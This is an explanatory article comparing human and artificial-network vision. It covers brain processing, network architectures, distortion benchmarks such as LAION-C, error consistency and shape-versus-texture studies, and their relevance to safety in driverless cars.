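# Human and machine vision: where people still see better, why, and what it means for safety-critical systems

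## How brains and artificial networks process images

Object recognition is the ability to identify what is in a scene from the light that reaches an eye or a camera. People do it within a fraction of a second, from most angles and in most weather. Machines did it poorly until 2012, when artificial neural networks began to win the field's main competition. An artificial neural network is a program made of layers of connected numerical units. Training on examples sets the strengths of the connections, called weights. Such networks now sort photographs, read medical scans and detect pedestrians for driverless cars, and researchers have spent more than a decade comparing them with human observers. This section follows one image, of a cyclist at dusk half hidden behind a parked van, through both systems.

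### The eye and the ventral stream

A driver sees only a small part of the street in fine detail at any moment. That detail comes from the fovea, the small central area of the retina where cones, the receptors for colour and detail, are densest. According to *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026), sharp vision covers only a few degrees of visual angle, and cone density falls more than tenfold within the central few tens of degrees. The cyclist will therefore probably first appear as a vague moving shape at the edge of the van, and the driver has to look directly at her to see more. People make such jumps of the eye, called saccades, two to four times a second, according to *Rapid visual adaptation persists across saccades*. Even so, Beatson and colleagues report that when people make a peanut butter sandwich, nearly all their fixations land on things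 like the jar, the knife, the bread and their own hands, and they never look directly at much of the room.

Driving is harder at dusk. People see with cones in daylight and with rods, which are more sensitive, in near-darkness. At light levels in between, both are active and share pathways to the brain. Rods are slower than cones and resolve less detail. They sum light over roughly 100 milliseconds to a second, compared with 10 to 50 milliseconds for cones, and the finest stripes they resolve are about ten times coarser (Zele and Cao, 2015, *Vision under mesopic and scotopic illumination*). Rods are also largely absent from the fovea (*Mobile Eye Tracking During Real-World Night Driving*), so they add little to the part of the eye that gives the most detail by day.

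The signal travels from the retina to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head, then through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). This pathway, called the ventral stream, supports object recognition. Cells in V1 respond to simple local features such as edges. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* describes responses in IT as selective for an object's identity and tolerant of changes in its position, size, pose and background.

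Timings are rough and depend on the method. In human brain scans, *Characterizing Spatiotemporal Population Receptive Fields in Human Visual Cortex with fMRI* found responses that took about 50 to 110 milliseconds to peak in V1 and 80 to 200 in a late ventral area. People can report an animal in a photograph from about 250 milliseconds after it appears, and can begin a selective eye movement after only 100 to 120, according to *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?*

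A single forward pass from V1 to IT would fit these times, and for years this was the standard explanation of quick recognition. But *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that the ventral stream has about as many feedback connections as forward ones. In recurrent processing, later stages send signals back to earlier ones, or a stage feeds its output back into itself, so the response develops over time.

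Recurrent processing seems to matter when an object, such as a cyclist, is half hidden. In *Beyond core object recognition*, Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019) recorded magnetic signals from the brains of 15 people who saw objects for 34 milliseconds that were either whole or 60% covered. The signals best distinguished whole objects 139 milliseconds after they appeared, and covered ones after 199 milliseconds. In some trials, a patterned mask followed the picture to cut recurrent processing short. The mask made people worse at categorising covered objects but had no significant effect for whole ones.

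It is less certain what the brain does with the extra time. Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, propose that recognising the obstacle helps. Once the system has identified the van, it can attribute the missing wheel and leg to the van, and has less reason to treat what remains visible as an unfamiliar object. They trained 23 network designs on pictures of overlapping clothes and bags, and this computation arose in recurrent designs but not in feedforward ones. Yet a feedforward network with enough layers did nearly as well as the best recurrent one. Accuracy rose with the number of successive processing steps, whether these came from extra layers or from repeated passes through the same ones. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioral Models of Human Visual Perception?*,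 point out that one can unroll any recurrent network that runs for a finite time into a feedforward network that computes the same thing. The delay in human brains is therefore only weak evidence that a machine needs feedback to recognise hidden objects, though it is good evidence about how people recognise them.

Even the first sweep may be less simple than the standard account suggests. In *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) recorded from two macaques and found two waves of V4 activity that predicted later activity in IT. V4 activity at 46 milliseconds predicted IT activity at 74, and V4 activity at about 80 predicted IT activity at about 120. The early wave matched simple visual features and the late one object categories. These are correlations in two animals, so they do not establish what causes the second wave.

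### From pixels to label scores

A car's camera records a street as a grid of numbers. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255. The camera has no fovea, and standard network designs process the whole grid in one forward pass.

The first layer of a convolutional network applies the same small filters, which are grids of weights, across the whole image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the grid by the weights and adds up the products. Most designs then replace negative totals with zero. With suitable weights, the total is high wherever the image contains a particular pattern, such as a vertical edge, so the totals form a map of where that pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps and can respond to combinations of edges.

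One network in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), for example, takes an image 224 pixels square and starts with 96 filters, each 7 pixels square. At several points it keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which halves the width of the maps of filter responses, until they are 14 positions across. The number of filters per layer rises to 512. Three final layers combine the results into 1,000 scores, one for each label. Given the image of the cyclist, early layers would respond to the rim of her wheel and the edge of the van. Only deeper layers, whose units draw on large regions, could combine wheel, arm and helmet.

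A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into squares with sides of P pixels, gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest version) and adds a code for the patch's position. It also puts one extra list, the classification token, at the start of the sequence. In the next step, called attention, the network computes how much each item in the sequence should count for every other item and for itself, then mixes their lists in those proportions. A small network then processes each mixed list separately. The smallest version has 12 layers, each consisting of these two steps,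 and then computes the label scores from the classification token. Even in the first layer, a patch can draw on any other patch, however far apart they are in the image.

Convolutional networks are built on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. A transformer must learn most of this from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. When trained on 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or beat them.

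In both designs the weights start as random numbers, and the first scores are meaningless. During training the network receives a labelled photograph and produces scores, which a standard formula converts into probabilities. A loss function then measures the error. A common choice is L = −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigned to the correct label; L is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The backpropagation algorithm works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight w would change L. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

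w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* trained its network on 1.2 million photographs, going through them about 80 times in batches of 128. This required about 750,000 weight updates and took three to four weeks. No one programs in what a wheel looks like. Training keeps whatever weights lower the loss on the photographs it uses.

### Shortcuts, unfamiliar images and the tasks a vehicle needs

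A network can lower its loss by using cues that have little to do with the object. A shortcut feature is a cue that predicts the right label in the training images but stops doing so when conditions change. Wichmann and Geirhos give the example of animal photographs. Photographers often take these like portraits, with the animal in focus and the background blurred, so blur alone is evidence for "animal". A network that relies on blur will do well on such photographs but poorly on animals in scenes that are sharp throughout.

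An out-of-distribution image differs in kind from those in the network's training set. ObjectNet, a collection of 50,000 photographs, contains many such images. It shows household objects such as mugs from varied viewpoints and against varied backgrounds, whereas ImageNet tends to show them in stereotypical positions. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) reports that convolutional networks that correctly named about 70% of ImageNet pictures did so for roughly 30% of ObjectNet pictures. Some of that drop comes from failing to pick the object out of the clutter rather than failing to recognise it, since networks do considerably better when a person first crops the picture to the object.

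Engineers treat classification, detection and tracking as separate tasks. Classification assigns a label to a whole image. Detection finds each object in the image and gives its position, usually as a labeled box. Older detectors slide a classifier across the image window by window, while many newer ones predict the box's coordinates directly. Birchfield (2026) covers both approaches in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook written largely by an AI model. Tracking links detections from one video frame to the next, so the system can treat a cyclist as one continuing object and estimate her speed and direction.

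Laboratory comparisons of people and machines mostly measure classification, because one label per picture is easy to score for both. A vehicle needs to classify objects, find them in the full scene and track them over time. A network might correctly label a cropped picture of a cyclist but miss her in the full frame. Or it might find her, lose her behind a van and treat her as a new object when she reappears, with no estimate of where she is heading.

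### What "human-level" compares

People comparing human and machine vision often treat three separate questions as one: whether a system is as accurate as a person, whether it makes the same mistakes, and whether it is safe enough to use.

The phrase "human-level" came from accuracy figures. In 2012 a convolutional network named AlexNet won the annual ImageNet contest, which had 1,000 categories, with an error rate of 16.4%, down from 25.8% the year before. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among a system's five best guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reported a human error rate of 5.1% for one annotator, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second annotator, with less practice, got 12.0% wrong on a smaller sample. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a network with a 4.94% error rate the following year, and by 2017, when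 the contest ended, 29 of the 38 teams had passed 95% accuracy.

So the human benchmark came essentially from one well-practised person, on a test that suited machines. Many of the human errors came from fine distinctions (the contest included 120 breeds of dog) and from not knowing that a label was available. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* itself cautioned that the result did not show that machine vision was better in general, and that machines still failed on cases trivial for people. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every remaining ImageNet mistake made by a few top models. They found that nearly half were not mistakes, while 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers.

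On some fairer tests, the best networks now match people's accuracy. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* tested 25 people and a range of networks on the same 600 ObjectNet pictures in ten categories. People got 92% right after seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds, and the best networks did about as well.

A person and a machine can be equally accurate and still make mistakes on different pictures. Two observers who each get 90% right may share all of their errors or none. Researchers use the term error consistency for the overlap beyond what the accuracies alone would produce. Much of the dispute in vision science has been about whether people and networks are alike in this way, and whether similar mechanisms are responsible. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue that a network can predict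 human responses well without sharing a mechanism with people, just as a digital clock perfectly predicts a mechanical one but works differently. They want controlled experiments that change one property of an image at a time, and they argue that networks fail to reproduce most of what such experiments have found in people.

In the talk *Aligning deep networks with human vision will require novel neural architectures*, Serre (2025) reported that of 367 networks his group checked, about 14% fell within the human range on ImageNet and about another 4% exceeded it. But when the group mapped which parts of a picture mattered, people picked out features such as an animal's face, while the networks often relied on the background.

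*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that more accurate networks tended to make errors more like those people make. In a 2023 review, Wichmann and Geirhos judged networks promising but not yet adequate as models of how people recognise objects, and noted that this judgement applied to the field as it stood then.

Safety in use also depends on factors such as how often hard cases arise and what the vehicle does when its perception is wrong, which are not captured by accuracy or similarity to human vision. A machine could make mistakes no person would make and still injure fewer people. Average error rates can also mislead. If a detector misses cyclists in 1% of video frames at random, tracking can usually fill in the missed frames and the car behaves normally, but the same 1% can cause a collision if the misses all involve cyclists half hidden at dusk.

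## Distorted photographs: how the accuracy gap narrowed

Dusk, rain and a dirty lens all degrade a picture, and for several years degraded pictures gave the clearest evidence that people see better than networks. Much of that evidence comes from researchers at the University of Tübingen in Germany and their collaborators, who have repeated the same basic experiment several times. They distort ordinary photographs by computer, then ask people and networks which of 16 categories, such as bird, bicycle or bottle, each photograph shows. In 2018 people were much more accurate. By 2025 the best networks were more accurate on average, though they still did not fail on the same pictures as people.

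### Noise and blur in 2018

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three convolutional networks, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on undistorted ImageNet photographs. The human data consisted of 82,880 answers from twelve experiments, one for each kind of distortion. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds. A noise pattern then replaced it to limit recurrent processing, which would have given people an advantage over feedforward networks.

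People and networks classified greyscale pictures about equally well. People were slightly better at low contrast, and much better when the researchers added noise, blurred the pictures or rotated them. When the noise was strong, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every picture, while people still spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories.

Training networks on distorted pictures helped only with the distortion in the training set. Networks trained on one distortion beat people on it by a wide margin. But a network trained on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, scored close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to a person. Even networks trained on eight distortions, with one of these two kinds of noise left out, got only 11 to 14%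 right on the missing kind. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained specifically on that noise got over 70%.

Geirhos and colleagues used a shower of confetti to illustrate the problem for driverless cars. A person who has never seen one can still recognise what is behind it, and a driverless car should be able to do the same without confetti in its training data. The possible distortions are endless, so nobody can train on all of them.

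### Larger training sets

Three years later, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people in 85,120 trials and compared them with 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images. Networks now did better on 12 of the sets, while people did better on the other five: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, blurred pictures, and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture.

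The size of the training set had the largest effect. Standard convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images, instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million, were more accurate than any network trained only on ImageNet. One of them, Noisy Student, was trained on 300 million images and beat people by a large margin overall. Architecture mattered less. Vision transformers did better than convolutional networks trained on the same amount of data, but the convolutional networks trained on more images were more accurate than a small transformer trained only on ImageNet.

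Two training methods that researchers had expected to bring networks closer to people helped little or did harm. Self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, coped with distortion about as well as ordinary ones. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, made networks more vulnerable to other changes. For example, rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

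People again saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and Geirhos and colleagues noted that they might do better with more time. So in 2021 the best networks matched or beat people's quick first impressions on most of the sets.

### Why the old distortions stopped being a fair test

An image is out-of-distribution only in relation to a particular training set. Blur was new to a network trained only on ImageNet, but blurred pictures are common on the web. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues warned that some of their test conditions, such as greyscale and low contrast, were probably present in the training data for CLIP, a network that learned from 400 million web images and their captions.

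The problem also affected ImageNet-C, for years the standard test of robustness. It consists of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital flaws such as compression artefacts. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images, and easily found pictures with the same flaws. A high score on ImageNet-C therefore no longer shows whether a network can handle unfamiliar flaws or was trained on images that contained them.

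Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions that should be very rare on the web. To check this, they used a CLIP network to compare the statistics of image features in each test set with those in the web collection. LAION-C was about 70 units from the web collection on this measure, and ImageNet-C about 40. They also point out that networks do worse on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence, since a test can be hard without being unfamiliar.

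### The LAION-C experiment

Li and colleagues selected 273 photographs in each of 16 categories from ImageNet's validation set and applied each distortion at five strengths, which gave about 131,000 images. They tested 58 vision networks and two multimodal models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Nineteen students gave a total of 11,400 answers in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the earlier experiments, and then had 2 seconds to click on a category. Each student saw 300 pictures with one distortion and 300 with another, and about six students saw each distortion.

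The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths. "Best network" is the highest score among the networks whose results Li and colleagues list separately. The last column is for a check described below.

| Distortion | What it does | Average person | Best person | Best network | One network after training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces tiles of the picture with other pictures of similar colour | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 80.6 |
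| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, bent vertical strokes | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates its colours | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, stars and squares | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 89.8 |
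| Stickers | Scatters small patches of other photographs over it | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 67.4 |

The best network was far ahead of the best person on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On the other three distortions, the two were within five points of each other. At the strongest level of vertical lines, people still beat every network.

Over all six distortions, the best network averaged 67.5% accuracy, GPT-4o 54.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% and the average person 47.0%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, similar to the networks that lost to people in 2018, got 19.9%, so the human advantage of 2018 was real and still holds against that kind of network.

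With scores this low, some pictures might have contained too little information for anyone to name the object. To check, Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer on about 336,000 photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy on pictures with the strongest vertical lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, and it reached at least 80% overall on every distortion except stickers. Li and colleagues give two conflicting sets of starting scores for shapes and stickers, so only their scores after training are safe to use. Most of the pictures therefore contained enough information to identify the object. Those with the strongest stickers may not have, since even the trained network got only 14.3% of them right.

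This check shows that information remained in the pictures, but not that a person could have used it. Li and colleagues suspect that the trained network relied on cues that people do not use.

### How far "superhuman" goes

Li and colleagues describe the best networks' performance as often superhuman. Comparing the best person with the best network is a strange way to test this, because it sets the best of about six people against the best of dozens of networks. The "best person" for the whole test is also a composite, since nobody saw more than two distortions. With 300 pictures per person, chance moves a score of 55% by about three points in either direction, so the small differences on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines mean little. Each person saw only about 60 pictures at each strength, so the human win on the strongest vertical lines is uncertain too.

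None of this restores the human lead. The gaps on the checkerboard and shapes are 35 and 41 points, far too large to be due to chance. A comparison with the average person favours the machines more. One network, a version of EVA-02, beat the average person on all six distortions.

The format of the test matters more. Observers had to choose one of 16 known categories, so a faint hint was often enough. A patch of water makes "boat" or "fish" a good guess even if neither is visible. A vehicle doesn't get this help, and it has to find objects as well as name them.

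Background cues may explain some of the networks' best results. The stickers cover about 66% of the object at the weakest setting and 92% at the strongest. Some transformers still named heavily covered objects correctly, and Li and colleagues think these networks relied on the visible background. They infer this from how little of the object was left, and have not tested which cues the networks used. If they are right, the networks were using a shortcut feature that would fail for a cyclist in an unusual place.

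The distortions are also deliberately artificial, because realistic ones would probably already be in the training data. The test is useful evidence that the best networks can handle some kinds of unfamiliar images, but it does not measure how well they handle fog, glare or darkness.

### Whether people and networks miss the same pictures

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, gave error consistency its formula by adapting Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters:

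κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. Expected agreement is the amount that their accuracies p₁ and p₂ would produce if their errors were unrelated:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose a person gets 90% of pictures right and a network gets 80%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If they actually agree on 80% of pictures, then κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. Out of 100 pictures, there are five that both get wrong, compared with two expected by chance. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

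The 2020 experiment compared people with 16 convolutional networks. On two of its image sets, line drawings and pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the networks' error consistency with people was close to zero. Yet the networks agreed strongly with one another, more than people agreed with each other. A recurrent network modelled on the ventral stream behaved like an ordinary feedforward one.

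The likely reason is that the networks had learned from the same photographs. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues found that two networks of different designs trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, had an error consistency of 0.74 on sketches. Two copies of ResNet-50 trained on different versions of ImageNet scored only 0.44. The researchers suggest that networks with the same training data find the same shortcuts.

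The 2021 study also found that on the five sets where people were more accurate than networks, the more accurate networks made errors more consistent with people's. This was not true on the 12 sets where networks were more accurate than people.

Li and colleagues report error consistency of 0 to 0.4 between people and networks on LAION-C, although the caption of their plot gives 0.15 to 0.45. They conclude that networks have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. This is plausible, but these numbers alone cannot establish it, because only one person saw each picture and so we don't know how consistent two people would have been with each other.

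Unequal accuracies also limit the score. In the example above, the person makes 10 errors and the network 20, so κ cannot exceed about 0.62 even if the network shares all 10 of the person's errors. On the checkerboard pictures, where the best network got 98.6% right and the average person 53.1%, the maximum is about 0.03. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, warn that a network can look less human-like simply because it is more accurate. They recommend choosing pictures that people get right half the time, which removes this effect.

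They also found that the measure is noisy. Even with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for one comparison is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in the 2021 study. When they reanalysed the published data with proper intervals, many of the differences between networks were not statistically significant, but the general gap between people and machines remained.

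In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) supply the human baseline that LAION-C lacks. They returned to the 2021 data, sorted the distortions by how hard people had found them, and left out pictures that nobody could recognise. Networks trained on both images and text came closest to people across the range of difficulty, but no network agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another.

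### Higher accuracy, less resemblance

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, propose that better networks do not necessarily become more like people because training for accuracy rewards any cue that works, including cues that brains do not use. Early on, better networks learned some of the features that primates rely on, but later gains came from other features.

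Their main evidence comes from recordings of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of monkeys. For each network, researchers fitted a formula that predicted the neurons' responses to pictures from the activity of the network's units, then tested it on recordings they hadn't used for fitting. Up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate networks gave better predictions, and the best explained around half of the variation in the responses. Above that level, more accurate networks gave worse predictions. A second set of recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural scenes, showed a similar reversal.

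The EVA-02 models do very well on LAION-C and exceed human accuracy on ImageNet, yet Linsley and colleagues found that they matched the inferior temporal cortex (IT) no better than MobileNetV3, a compact network from 2019.

The researchers found the same pattern in the parts of a picture that networks rely on. In an online game, people marked the parts that helped them recognise the object. The researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. A network of moderate accuracy matched people most closely, capturing about half of the variation in their marks. More accurate networks matched them much less closely, and some even relied on watermarks.

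These are correlations across networks that differ in many ways, and no feature of design or training explained why some of the most accurate ones matched IT better than others. The team got stronger evidence by training networks both to name objects and to rely on the regions that people had marked, which improved the networks' match with IT. These designs can learn a more human-like strategy, but ordinary training does not lead them to it. The result supports the explanation but does not prove that the pursuit of accuracy caused the decline.

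The explanation also fits the older finding that more accurate networks made more human-like errors, since many of the networks in those studies were on the rising part of the curve. The divergence looks stronger on some measures than on others. The match with neurons falls, while in the 2021 data the overlap in errors mostly stopped increasing where networks were more accurate than people.

In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) looked at which wrong answers people and networks give. If an observer calls cats "dog" more often than it calls dogs "cat", the confusion has a direction. For each pair of categories i and j, they measured the difference |Cᵢⱼ − Cⱼᵢ|, where Cᵢⱼ is the share of pictures of i that receive the answer j. They then examined how many pairs showed any difference and how large it was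 in those pairs.

An analysis of the answers from the 2018 experiments found that people had directional confusions in 71% of category pairs, with an average difference of 4 percentage points. Networks had them in only 54% of pairs, but the average difference was 14 points. People's errors were spread over many categories, while the networks' errors were concentrated in a few, such as bottles for ResNet-152. The categories that drew the most errors varied with the distortion.

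Training on distorted pictures weakened the networks' confusions but did not spread them as widely as people's. Fifteen newer systems, including vision transformers, also had fewer but stronger directional confusions than people. The fifteen included the networks that the Tübingen benchmark ranks as most human-like on error consistency.

Some of these differences are less certain than others. The count of pairs includes any difference, however small, so it grows with the number of answers collected, and individual people scored lower on it than the pooled group. The size of the differences is more reliable, because every person scored well below the original networks. But those networks were less accurate than people on most of the distortions, and a network that makes more errors has more of them to accumulate. The newer systems are better evidence because several match or beat people's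 accuracy and still differ from people on a measure that adjusts for the total amount of error.

Caglar and colleagues also argue that these patterns affect how well a system preserves information as pictures get worse. In the real data, accuracy accounts for most of that relationship, and the evidence that the patterns matter independently of accuracy comes mainly from simulations.

### Whether safety needs human-like vision

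In *Do machines see like humans?*, Geirhos (2022) suggests that engineers need not copy human vision. He compares their work to the history of flight, in which inventors failed for centuries by copying feathers and flapping wings, then succeeded once they understood aerodynamics. He notes that none of the most successful networks in the 2021 study was especially faithful to biology. Li and colleagues add that the best networks now seem to use many cues, so a distortion that removes one cue does not necessarily make them fail.

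Different errors can even be an advantage when a person and a machine check each other. In the worked example, both would be wrong on 2 pictures in 100 if their errors were unrelated, and on 10 if the network shared all of the person's errors.

Xu and colleagues argue the opposite, that a system with human-like errors is more predictable and people can therefore better judge when to trust it. This is reasonable, but their data consist of answers to distorted photographs, and they did not test how well users anticipate a network's mistakes.

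Whether it helps for a machine to make different errors from a person depends on the person's role. Someone who has time to examine the same image independently benefits if the machine's errors are unlike their own. But a driver supervising a car has to notice a mistake within seconds, which is harder if it is one that no person would make.

Networks trained on the same photographs tend to fail on the same pictures, even when their designs differ. Using a second network to check the first may therefore add much less protection than the second network's accuracy suggests.

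## Silhouettes and textures: recognising objects by overall shape

Silhouettes were one of the five kinds of picture on which people beat networks in the 2021 Tübingen comparison. A silhouette has no colour, texture or inner detail, so only the outline shows what the object is. In September 2026 Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University reported in *iScience* that people still recognised silhouettes better than any of the more than 200 networks tested.

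The team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories to find out which cues people and networks relied on. The objects included cats, butterflies, cars and corn on the cob, and the team varied overall shape, inner parts and texture separately (Voss, *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, 2026). According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), some pictures were solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a pattern, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. In a third kind, rows of small objects filled the picture, which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline.

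No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, and every network did worse than people when only the silhouette was left. Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle* reports that networks took some of the altered pictures for crossword puzzles. A network always has to choose one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and "crossword puzzle" is among them.

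Press coverage of the study gives no accuracies for people or networks, so it can support a claim about which did better, but not by how much. Südostschweiz describes the 200 networks as varied in design and training, but networks trained on the same photographs tend to fail on the same pictures, so their results provide much less evidence than 200 independent tests would.

Voss reports that the researchers consider the gap structural, not a problem of data or scale. Yet according to the same article, their leading explanation is training on large photo collections, in which texture reliably predicts the label. If that is right, training on different data should reduce the gap, and several groups have tried this.

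### The cat with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) made the idea that networks rely on texture widely known. The researchers used style transfer to give the shape of one object the surface of another. Their best-known picture has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People mostly answered according to shape, while four networks mostly answered according to texture, with labels such as "elephant", "can" and "clock", as Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) recounts.

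Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when the two cues conflict. If S answers match the shape and T answers match the texture, then

shape bias = S / (S + T)

Suppose a network classifies 20 such pictures, 4 by shape, 12 by texture and 4 as something else. Its shape bias is 4 / (4 + 12), or 25%. In the 2018 experiment, people scored about 96%, and the four networks scored between 17% and 43%.

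The formula ignores answers that match neither cue. A second network that named the shape in 3 pictures, the texture in 1 and something else in 16 would have a shape bias of 75%, although it recognised fewer shapes than the first. So a high shape bias does not show that a network is good at recognising shapes.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) challenges the 2018 conclusion. Its method suppresses shape, texture or colour and measures how much accuracy falls, whereas the 2018 study put shape and texture in conflict. By this test, convolutional networks trained on everyday photographs depend mainly on shape, and more on local shape, such as the curve of an ear, than on the whole outline. The two results are compatible, because a network can lose most of its accuracy when shape is suppressed and still classify by texture when the two cues conflict.

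### Local contours and whole outlines

In 2016 *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* tested networks on 61 everyday objects shown in colour, in grey and as silhouettes. It also compared the networks' responses to other sets of shapes with people's judgements of them. Networks trained only on photographs were sensitive to small differences in shape, and their responses matched many of the human judgements.

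*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* tested whether networks recognise objects by their overall shape. Its first experiment filled 40 silhouettes, 20 of animals and 20 of manufactured objects, with the texture of a different object. Shape had some influence on the networks' answers for manufactured objects but little or none for animals. A later experiment rearranged the parts of silhouettes, which kept the local features but destroyed the overall shape. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks mostly gave the same labels as before. When the researchers instead altered the edges at a fine scale but kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty recognising the objects, while the networks failed.

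Nicholas Baker and James Elder refined this test in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (2022). They cut animal silhouettes in two, flipped one half left to right and rejoined the halves so that the outline stayed continuous. This preserved almost all of the local contour, but the halves no longer formed a coherent animal. People became less accurate at recognising the animals, while the change had little effect on the networks. Changes to training and design meant to make the networks more like brains, including recurrent connections, did not make them sensitive to how the parts were arranged.

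Those results make the New York experiment harder to interpret. An intact black silhouette contains the whole outline and every local piece of it, so a network could name a rabbit from its ears alone. A good score on silhouettes would therefore not prove that a network uses overall shape. A bad score is also ambiguous. Flat black objects are rare in photographs, so a network may fail because they are unfamiliar, whereas people have seen shadows, road signs and cartoons all their lives.

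A better test keeps the pieces the same and changes only their arrangement. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses pairs of pictures made from the same parts, arranged to show a different object in each. A network gets credit only if it identifies both. A network that uses only small patches scored at chance, so local features are not enough. Scores varied widely across the 86 networks tested. The best were large vision transformers trained either on images without labels or on images paired with text. Their performance collapsed when the researchers restricted attention to nearby patches, which indicates that these networks were combining distant parts of the picture.

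The 2022 finding does not hold for all networks. Some newer ones are sensitive to how parts fit together, although the New York team found none that matched people on silhouettes.

### Broken contours and three-dimensional shape

People can also recognise an object when much of its outline is missing, by linking separate pieces of edge into one contour. This is called contour integration. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested it in 50 people and 1,038 networks, using black-and-white pictures of objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels. The pictures were heavily fragmented at first and became more complete.

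People were accurate even with few fragments, while most of the networks scored barely above chance. People also did better with short lines that followed the contour than with dots, which have no direction. Networks that also did better with lines tended to be more accurate overall, and the advantage of lines over dots grew with the size of the training set. Networks trained on roughly five billion images began to approach human accuracy.

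This is hard to reconcile with the claim that scale makes no difference, but it does not show what the networks learned from the extra images. Collections of that size include drawings, logos and diagrams as well as photographs. The largest networks may have learned a general way of linking edges, or they may have seen more pictures made of broken lines.

A much smaller change can produce some of the same ability. Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes work by Fenil Doshi and colleagues, who trained feedforward networks to find a contour among scattered pieces of edge. The networks did best when trained on the gently curving contours that people find easiest, and this training generalised to a wide range of other curvatures. Training on different curvatures did not generalise in this way. The networks had no feedback connections, so this kind of grouping does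 not require recurrence.

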